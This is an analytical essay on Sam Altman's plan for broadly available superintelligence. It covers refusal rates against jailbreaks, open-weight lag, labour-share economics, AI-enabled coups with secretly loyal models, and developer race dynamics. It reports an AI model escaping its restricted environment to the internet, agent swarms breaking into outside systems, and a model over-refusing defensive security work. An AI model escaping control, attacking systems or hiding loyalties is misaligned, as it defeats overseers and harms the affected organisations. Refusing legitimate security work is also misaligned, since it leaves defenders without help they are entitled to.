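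The safety of the public tier depends on how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, since OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to block dangerous answers and makes Astra refuse more for accounts that look risky. But skilled attackers learn from each refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was taking more and more effort.

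Stricter safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra would sometimes slow or stop defensive security work, and would do so more often at launch than the company ultimately intended. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, restrictions meant to protect defenders can mainly slow down the people who follow them.

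### How long can a restriction last?

Tiered access works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people can download a model's weights, they can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can take the copies back. Any restriction therefore works only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, the head start from Mythos Preview would have run out around August 2026, and the one from Astra would run out around January 2027.

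The four-month figure is an average for general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. Open-weight models may do well on popular benchmarks without matching the best closed models on long, difficult attacks. Their developers could also stop publishing their strongest models. But attackers don't need the best model if a weaker one can find a flaw that nobody has repaired.

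Four months is enough time to fix some software. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so repairs can reach most users within weeks, but many routers and industrial machines go without updates for years. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. A four-month restriction would be too short to develop a vaccine, even if society knew in advance which pathogen to expect.

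Some defences work against threats that nobody has identified yet. Clean indoor air and stockpiles of good masks would help against many airborne diseases, and redesigned software could remove whole classes of flaws. These defences take years to put in place, so people would have to start long before the dangerous abilities became public. The safe order for these abilities would be alignment, then defence, then wide access, but Altman's list has no separate step for defence.

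## Would broad access spread wealth and power?

Even if everyone could safely use a superintelligence, a few companies might still own the computers it runs on, keep the profits and write the rules. Altman's phrase "widely available" covers four things that people can have separately:

| What a person has | What it allows | Someone who has only this |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Getting an AI to do things | A student with a free chatbot account |
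| Ownership of computing | Deciding who may run what on the chips | A landlord who leases a data centre to an AI company |
| A share of the profits | An income when AI does well | An investor with non-voting shares |
| A say over the rules | Influence over what AI may do, and for whom | A voter in a country that regulates foreign AI |

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electricity changed people's lives mostly through its use, which didn't require owning shares in a power station. But private utilities left most American farms without power until the 1930s, when federally financed cooperatives began to build the lines. Customers owned these cooperatives, so they also got a share of any surplus and a vote in board elections.

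OpenAI's plan promises everyone a personal AGI, but only "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. Altman's earlier idea of giving everyone a compute budget would come closer to ownership if people could sell or lend the computing they didn't need.

### A trillion AIs instead of one

In 2026 Altman increasingly defended wide access as protection against concentrated power. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes him describing the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and opposing a single model as "the machine god". He added that humanity had lost in the long run every time it traded liberty for safety. That claim is too strong, because the traffic laws and driving licences that he and Pachocki hold up as a model of resilience trade a little liberty for safety.

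Sam Altman said in August that people should "deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also worried about AI escaping human control, but he thought this fear could lead people to accept control by a few.

Altman gave his fullest argument in October, in the interview with Cheeky Pint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman reasons that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep one another in check. He once expected AI to develop towards one centralised mind, but now thinks that teams of agents can check and compete with one another in a similar way.

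Ten people could own all trillion AIs, even though that number would come to about 120 for each person on Earth. The argument also depends on the AIs being independent. A judge, a journalist and an opposition politician can check one another because they answer to different people and want different things. A trillion copies of one company's model would have the same training and blind spots, and the company could alter or switch off every one. Altman's preference is therefore more about how intelligent each AI should be than about who should control it.

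### Would society be rich enough, and would people find new work?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He expected people to find new things to do and society to get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before.

The arithmetic behind the first expectation is sound. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60, so the owners of capital receive 940. A 10% tax on their income would raise 94 units, nearly as much as the whole economy used to produce. The country could easily afford to support everyone, but someone would still have to make the owners pay, and they would have a great deal of money to spend on resisting.

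The second expectation is weaker. People found new work after earlier inventions because machines took over some tasks and left others that people still did better or more cheaply. A superintelligence that could do virtually any task could do the new work too. Altman answers that people care about other people and not very much about machines, which would preserve some jobs. He and Pachocki also think that deciding what is worth doing will be a key role for people in the long term. But people can earn an income from deciding only if they own something or somebody else needs their decisions.

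### The two-dollar hour

If AI can do an hour of a translator's work equally well for $2, clients won't pay a person $30 for it, so competition pushes the translator's pay for that work towards $2. Pay could stay higher if clients valued having a human do the translation. The translator could also move to a task that AI can't do as cheaply, and that task might become more valuable as everything else became abundant.

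*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that where people can measure performance, prices will fall to the cost of computing, and the profit will go to whoever supplies the computing or verifies and insures the result. It predicts that elsewhere, goods with proof of human origin will sell at a premium. Sport is the clearest case because, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, spectators value human struggle and achievement. People still watch human chess tournaments, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But very few players earn a living from chess, so a preference for humans doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone.

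A wage of $2 wouldn't necessarily make the translator poor, because the same competition lowers prices. If the translator used to spend the whole $30 on things that AI can now make for a fifteenth of the price, $2 would buy as much as before. But if $10 of the $30 went on rent and the rent didn't fall, the translator would need $11.33 rather than $2 to live as before.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model on this reasoning. By his definition, AGI exists when people know how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. In the simplest version, where growth depends on every kind of work, total output eventually becomes

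$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and $A$ is the output from each unit of computing. Total wages are $AH$, so labour's share of income is $H/(Q+H)$. If $H$ and $A$ are both 1, the result is:

| Computing power, as a multiple of what would replace all workers | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
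|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 1% |

In Restrepo's model, wages don't fall, but they stop growing with the economy. People might keep doing some kinds of work because the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. Pay for that work would still be limited, since firms would automate it as soon as a person cost more than the computing needed to replace them.

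Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. He adds that wages and returns to land combined would still rise, but workers who own no land wouldn't receive the returns to land. Thompson and colleagues object that his comparison starts from no automation at all. They argue that workers could still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

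### Does labour's share have to fall to zero?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion by considering how capital and labour work together. They argue that accumulating capital has usually raised wages because extra hammers make hands more valuable and each hammer less valuable. Once robots can supply the hands, capital owners can keep adding both, and nearly all income eventually goes to those owners. But if AI leaves people with even a few essential tasks, demand for those tasks could soar and labour's share of income might increase.

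*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out a case in between. Suppose output depends on cognitive work $X_c$ and physical work $X_p$ according to

$$Y \propto X_c^{\,1-\beta}\,X_p^{\,\beta}$$

and no machine can ever do one essential physical task. Labour then keeps a share $\beta$ of all income, however much computing power the economy has. With $\beta = 0.3$, workers would receive 30% of an ever-larger total. "Ever" is a strong condition, and Altman's own forecast includes robots that mine, drive and build factories.

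In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that a share of zero is a "knife-edge" case. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at every task, or capital must grow without limit. For unlimited growth, the following has to stay true however much capital already exists:

$$r > \delta + \rho$$

Here $r$ is what an extra unit of capital earns in a year, $\delta$ is the share of its value lost to wear and obsolescence, and $\rho$ is the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5%. If robots earn 30% of their cost each year, lose 20% of their value, and savers want 5%, investors keep adding more robots. If newer models make robots obsolete faster, so that they lose 28% a year, the stock stops growing and workers keep part of the income. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes each machine a worse investment, even though it also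 makes machines better substitutes for people.

Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%, but who owns the capital becomes a pressing question long before that. He finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, and in one of his scenarios it reaches 70%. Workers in the United States would then receive roughly half their present share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that their share had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further but still raise average wages, because a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more. It also warns that wages could fall in some sectors.

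Average pay among people with jobs can also rise while total wages fall. In Edhan and Hellman's model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), jobs disappear near full automation while pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises. For example, if 100 people earn $50,000 each and later only 20 have jobs, at $100,000 each, average pay has doubled but total wages have dropped from $5 million to $2 million. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point when income from machines and AI generates enough savings to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Until then, workers' savings help finance the machines that replace them.

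### Who would own the capital?

If most income goes to capital, ownership largely determines who gets rich. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many poorer households' main asset is a modest house, which doesn't help produce chips or robots. Trammell and Patel compare distributions by their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest recorded figure for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In a fully automated economy without redistribution, American incomes could become more unequal than that, because they would follow the ownership of capital.

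Many poor countries have grown by importing machines and putting cheap labour to work with them. This would no longer help if machines didn't need the labour, and a government might then face mass unemployment with no AI companies of its own to tax.

Giving everyone a personal AGI wouldn't solve this. Altman predicts the greatest boom in small businesses ever, though he conceded in August that it would come more slowly than he once thought. But if every competitor has an equally good assistant, competition passes most of the gains on to customers, and the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as chips or land, keep much of the rest. People would benefit as consumers but might not have an income.

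Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. Albrecht objects that while the economy still needs workers, taxing capital hurts them by reducing investment, which lowers wages. Both positions can be right, because such a tax could suit a fully automated economy but do harm during the transition to it.

Such a tax would also become harder for one country to collect. Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, they put all their returns into the other. The second country would have twice as much capital as the first after more than eight years if returns are 5% a year, but in less than one year if they are 100%.

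Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, paying its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund. Such payments give people a share of the profits without requiring them to own or run anything, but they last only as long as the state chooses to make them.

### What the job figures show so far

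*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest payroll study, finds no general loss of jobs to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The study used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026.

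The 19% is a relative figure. If jobs for young people in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean jobs in exposed ones had shrunk by about 11%. The gap has grown by roughly half a percentage point a month, according to Fortune (2026). It persisted when Brynjolfsson excluded the technology sector and allowed for remote work.

A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year, and interest rates had already risen sharply, so AI probably doesn't explain the earliest part of the decline. According to Brookings, several of the best-known studies compare employment trends with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. These comparisons can reveal a pattern, but they don't show whether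 any particular employer used AI instead of hiring a graduate.

These findings are very limited evidence about superintelligence. Experienced workers may be doing well because they have judgement that today's AI lacks, and a superintelligence would have that judgement. In Restrepo's model, a labour market can also look healthy until shortly before wages fall. When computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, people can keep high wages as long as some essential part of their work can't be automated, but their pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last part. A fall in hiring for beginners also doesn't prove that AI will replace everyone else.

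### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Coup plotters today need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If AI replaced all but two of them, that chance would rise to 81%.

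Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- Heads of state or company leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Insiders train a secret loyalty into AI systems, which armies and governments then adopt.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Wide access would help guard against a coup by people with exclusive access to powerful AI, because others would have comparable systems. It would do little to stop a president who replaced the army with obedient robots. It could make secret loyalties more dangerous, because a hidden flaw can do more damage when every institution relies on the same model. Aligning AI with its users wouldn't help either, since the people plotting a coup would also be users. The three researchers want developers to make AI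 refuse to assist with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several bodies that can watch one another.

That last recommendation conflicts with some restrictions that protect against misuse. Reserving the strongest hacking tools for a few vetted organisations keeps them away from criminals, but it also gives those organisations nearly exclusive access. Giving the tools to rival institutions, such as different branches of government, would be a reasonable compromise, although each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

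One good reply is that software can't occupy a capital city. Armies would first have to adopt autonomous weapons in large numbers, which would give parliaments time to set rules. Courts, police forces and rival companies would also have AI. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for the danger rests on how ordinary coups fail. The reply is strongest if AI improves gradually, and much weaker if a fast feedback loop in AI research puts one developer far ahead within months, before other institutions have comparable systems.

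### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states depend less on people and have less reason to treat them well.

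Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for a human manager, and a person who refused to delegate would fall behind too. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens' education. The companies use their wealth to influence the law, and the new law makes it easier to replace more people. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and every citizen had a personal AGI.

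States funded by oil instead of taxes are a partial precedent, since many give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

One objection is that people don't have to be economically useful to have rights. In many countries, retired people receive large public pensions. But they vote in large numbers, and workers expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether such support would survive if hardly anyone worked.

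A stronger reply is that good AI advisers could warn people about the trend and help them organise against it. Whether this would work depends on whose wishes the AI is aligned with. A superintelligence that acted on what people collectively want, which is Altman's standard, would presumably try to preserve their influence. AI systems that each served one customer would try to preserve it only if the customers could agree to act together, and competition makes that hard.

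Trammell and Patel think democracy can survive. They argue that as long as it does, redistribution should become easier in one respect, because high incomes will no longer be needed to encourage hard work. They also suggest that real power may come from being able to cause destruction, not just from being necessary for production. That is an uncomfortable source of equality, because defences against misuse are meant to remove this ability. Their comparison with exercise is more helpful. People started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit, and societies could likewise deliberately maintain the political power that people used to get from work.

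Workers can strike and taxpayers can press their demands most effectively while employers and governments still need them. A legal right to a share of the profits, or to a vote on the rules, would therefore be easier to win before superintelligence exists than during the access step, which Altman places after it.

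## Can the order be kept while developers compete?

Altman's plan puts alignment first, but no company can make its rivals do the same. If one developer waits for a solution and another carries on, the second may build a superintelligence first, aligned or not. In that case, the developer that waited would have lost its business without making anyone safer.

### What a developer gains by racing

Suppose developers A and B are equally fast, and superintelligence is worth 100 to whichever builds it first. Each can wait until somebody solves alignment, or race. Racing brings a 20% chance of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's expected payoff followed by B's:

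| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A races | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

The developers would each get more if both waited (50) than if both raced (40). But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 80 instead of 50, and if B races, A gets 40 instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of an accident can change the game. A disaster might be far worse than losing the race, because it could kill the people who caused it. If the disaster has probability $p$ and costs a developer a further $L$, racing against a rival that waits is worth $100(1-p) - pL$. Waiting is better when

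$$p > \frac{50}{100+L}$$

With $L = 0$, a developer prefers to wait only if the risk exceeds 50%. If the disaster is four times as bad as the prize is good ($L = 400$), it prefers to wait once the risk exceeds 10%. Above that threshold, each developer will wait if it trusts the other to wait. But if B is racing anyway, A faces much the same danger whatever it does, so it still gains by racing. Fear of disaster therefore leads developers to wait only if both feel it and each knows that the other does.

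Verification can supply that knowledge even if inspectors miss some cheating. In the original game, suppose B would discover a secret training run with probability $d$, early enough to restart and make the race even again. Racing would then be worth $80(1-d) + 40d$ to A, which is less than 50 once $d$ is above 75%.

The law can work even if developers don't trust each other, because a penalty of more than 40 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. This applies only to companies that the law can reach. A developer with a large lead can also wait, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

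This simple game leaves out some rewards for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies often become interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

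### Pauses and delays in 2026

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. This follows the same reasoning as the payoff table.

Both leading companies nevertheless held back work later in the year, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer. The other main cases were these:

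| Step | Length | What ended it, or its state in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI tightened security and restarted the large run on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | Not published | OpenAI wrote of it in the past tense on 30 November but gave no end date |
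| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Indefinite | Reports of the decision gave no new release date |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Due to end in January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety work |

OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone. OpenAI paused in September after a model escaped its restricted environment and reached the internet, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic delayed training in November because it wanted time to protect its model better against theft and to improve its alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No similar incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

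So developers can wait while their rivals continue, which the simplest version of the game rules out. But they waited for weeks, to repair particular faults, and planned to continue afterward. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, the company forgoes about as much progress by waiting six weeks as it would have by waiting 12 weeks then.

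Rivals didn't stop in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei's essay, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had presumably trained most of them earlier, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit the pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after its stock-market debut. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay may cost less than companies fear.

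OpenAI described a greater disadvantage, saying its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had written earlier that month that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Slowdowns became more common, but by December the companies still hadn't agreed on those bars.

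### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a way for developers to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for doing so. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His essay linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter whose name he took up, but a letter can't make anyone wait. He proposed three steps:

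1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised the same within hours, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

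Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, but Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This matters for the race because a competitor can rely only on what evaluators are free to report, and that freedom has limits. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report.

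The second step has a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. On the third step, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help create a shared fear of accidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

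Amodei's November essay went further and outlined a law. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block them from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved too. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, so that people could study the model first. An agency could extend the wait.

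Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which exempts safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

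The gap between the 14-day and 60-day waits is roughly what one would expect from the payoff table. A company can offer a short wait on its own, and will accept a longer one if the law also imposes it on competitors.

### The White House accord and the standards body

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The companies promised four layers of control: technical safeguards and monitoring, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

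The accord is a single page and entirely voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It specifies no common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both keep their word while meeting very different standards. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027, so the companies were still policing themselves in December.

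A joint standards body could make developers' promises easier to compare. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These include the provisional name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a planned launch by early 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support independent testing before release, set incident-reporting rules, accredit auditors and spell out what the companies' existing promises require.

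The companies first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, 李 reports, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both men later signed the accord, which suggests that they gave up little by signing.

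The planners modeled SAFA on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. But American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would have neither advantage at first. Meta and developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, so members would still face competition from them. Meta and Nvidia object that SAFA would protect the three largest developers from smaller ones. Any standard that incumbents write carries that risk. A government regulator could reduce it, but both companies opposed that too.

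New voluntary commitments were still being made in December. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles convened. The principles call for "prudence at the frontier", but their backers say they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

Binding rules are further from taking effect but would change developers' payoffs more. In November Australia's government announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't published a draft law or a starting date. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and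 independent monitors inside AI companies, along with a revised bill in Congress that treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Evaluators, monitors and incident reports would provide the verification that the voluntary pauses lacked. Making every developer wait would require another rule, such as Amodei's speed limit.

### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the race could end, as The Information first reported. That report relied on unnamed sources, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, so the details are less certain than those in his essays.

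- An international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors the world's computing power. Altman reportedly favours this.
- The leading developers merge into one organisation, like the European physics laboratory CERN. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky.

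Altman said of the last one, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Infobae reports that he included it for completeness, and that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to promote. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. The two statements are consistent, since a developer in the payoff table would also prefer that everyone wait, but would race until they did.

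Neither nickname matches what Hassabis currently proposes. He has advocated a CERN for AI in the past, but in July 2026 he called for a standards body backed by the American government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The body would work like FINRA and leave the companies separate, which is much closer to SAFA than to a merger.

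Yudkowsky is an even worse fit. In a 2022 essay he used burning all the world's GPUs as an example of a drastic act that could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He added that he didn't advocate it and wanted only to show how powerful an AI it would need. His purpose was to prevent a disaster, whereas the firm in Altman's version wants to get rid of its competitors. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including whoever is ahead.

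The other two endgames have serious weaknesses. The IAEA monitors uranium and reactors, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but they would find it much harder to detect a better training method. Inspectors also can't compel a country to cooperate. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A merged laboratory would end the race among its members, but anyone who stayed out could keep racing. It would also concentrate superintelligence in one organisation, which Altman's plan is meant to avoid.

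### "Pacing 2.0"

A week after the meeting, The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to work out when AI becomes too powerful to develop or release safely. The effort, which staff called "pacing 2.0", would limit AI systems that can continuously improve themselves, according to a post quoted in Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*.

OpenAI hasn't published anything under that name, but its 30 November statement on limits to superintelligence comes closest. OpenAI presents shared standards as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind. To help establish a common measure, it published its own perplexity figures over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. This is a small unilateral step towards verification, though outsiders can't check the figures without access to the models and the test data.

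The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. An agreement on perplexity would also encourage companies to put their effort into whatever it didn't measure, such as better tools or more copies.

### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that needs no agreement among companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could give the rival permanent dominance. It would begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and then, if necessary, physically attack data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters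 nuclear war.

In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone without requiring anyone to trust the others. But a state has to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it. This is harder than recognising a nuclear launch, because an intelligence explosion driven by software could take place inside data centres that look unchanged from outside. A government that waited for proof might act too late, while one that acted on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary training run. Even successful deterrence would only give states more time, and they would still have to use it to solve alignment.

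### A prohibition and a treaty

Others want to make waiting compulsory. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is Altman's first step, except that a developer couldn't declare alignment solved by itself. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Restricting releases alone wouldn't be enough, because a company could run a self-improving system internally without ever releasing it.

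The statement doesn't explain who would measure the consensus or enforce the ban. Because capability rises continuously, regulators would also need to set the limit well below superintelligence. But scientists may not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying systems close to it, so a temporary ban could become permanent.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, filled in many of the details in a draft treaty published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Countries would register and monitor clusters of advanced chips and ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. Inspectors would verify compliance, and members could act against countries that refused to join.

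Of these proposals, the draft treaty does the most to solve the problem of waiting alone, since it combines verification with penalties, but better algorithms would undermine it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after ten years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 59,000 times as much computing today. MIRI's researchers therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient AI, which would be much harder to police than chips because it can be done on a whiteboard. The United States and China would have to accept all this while each suspected the other of cheating, and if only one of them kept the treaty, that country would be worse off than with no treaty.

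### The case for not slowing down

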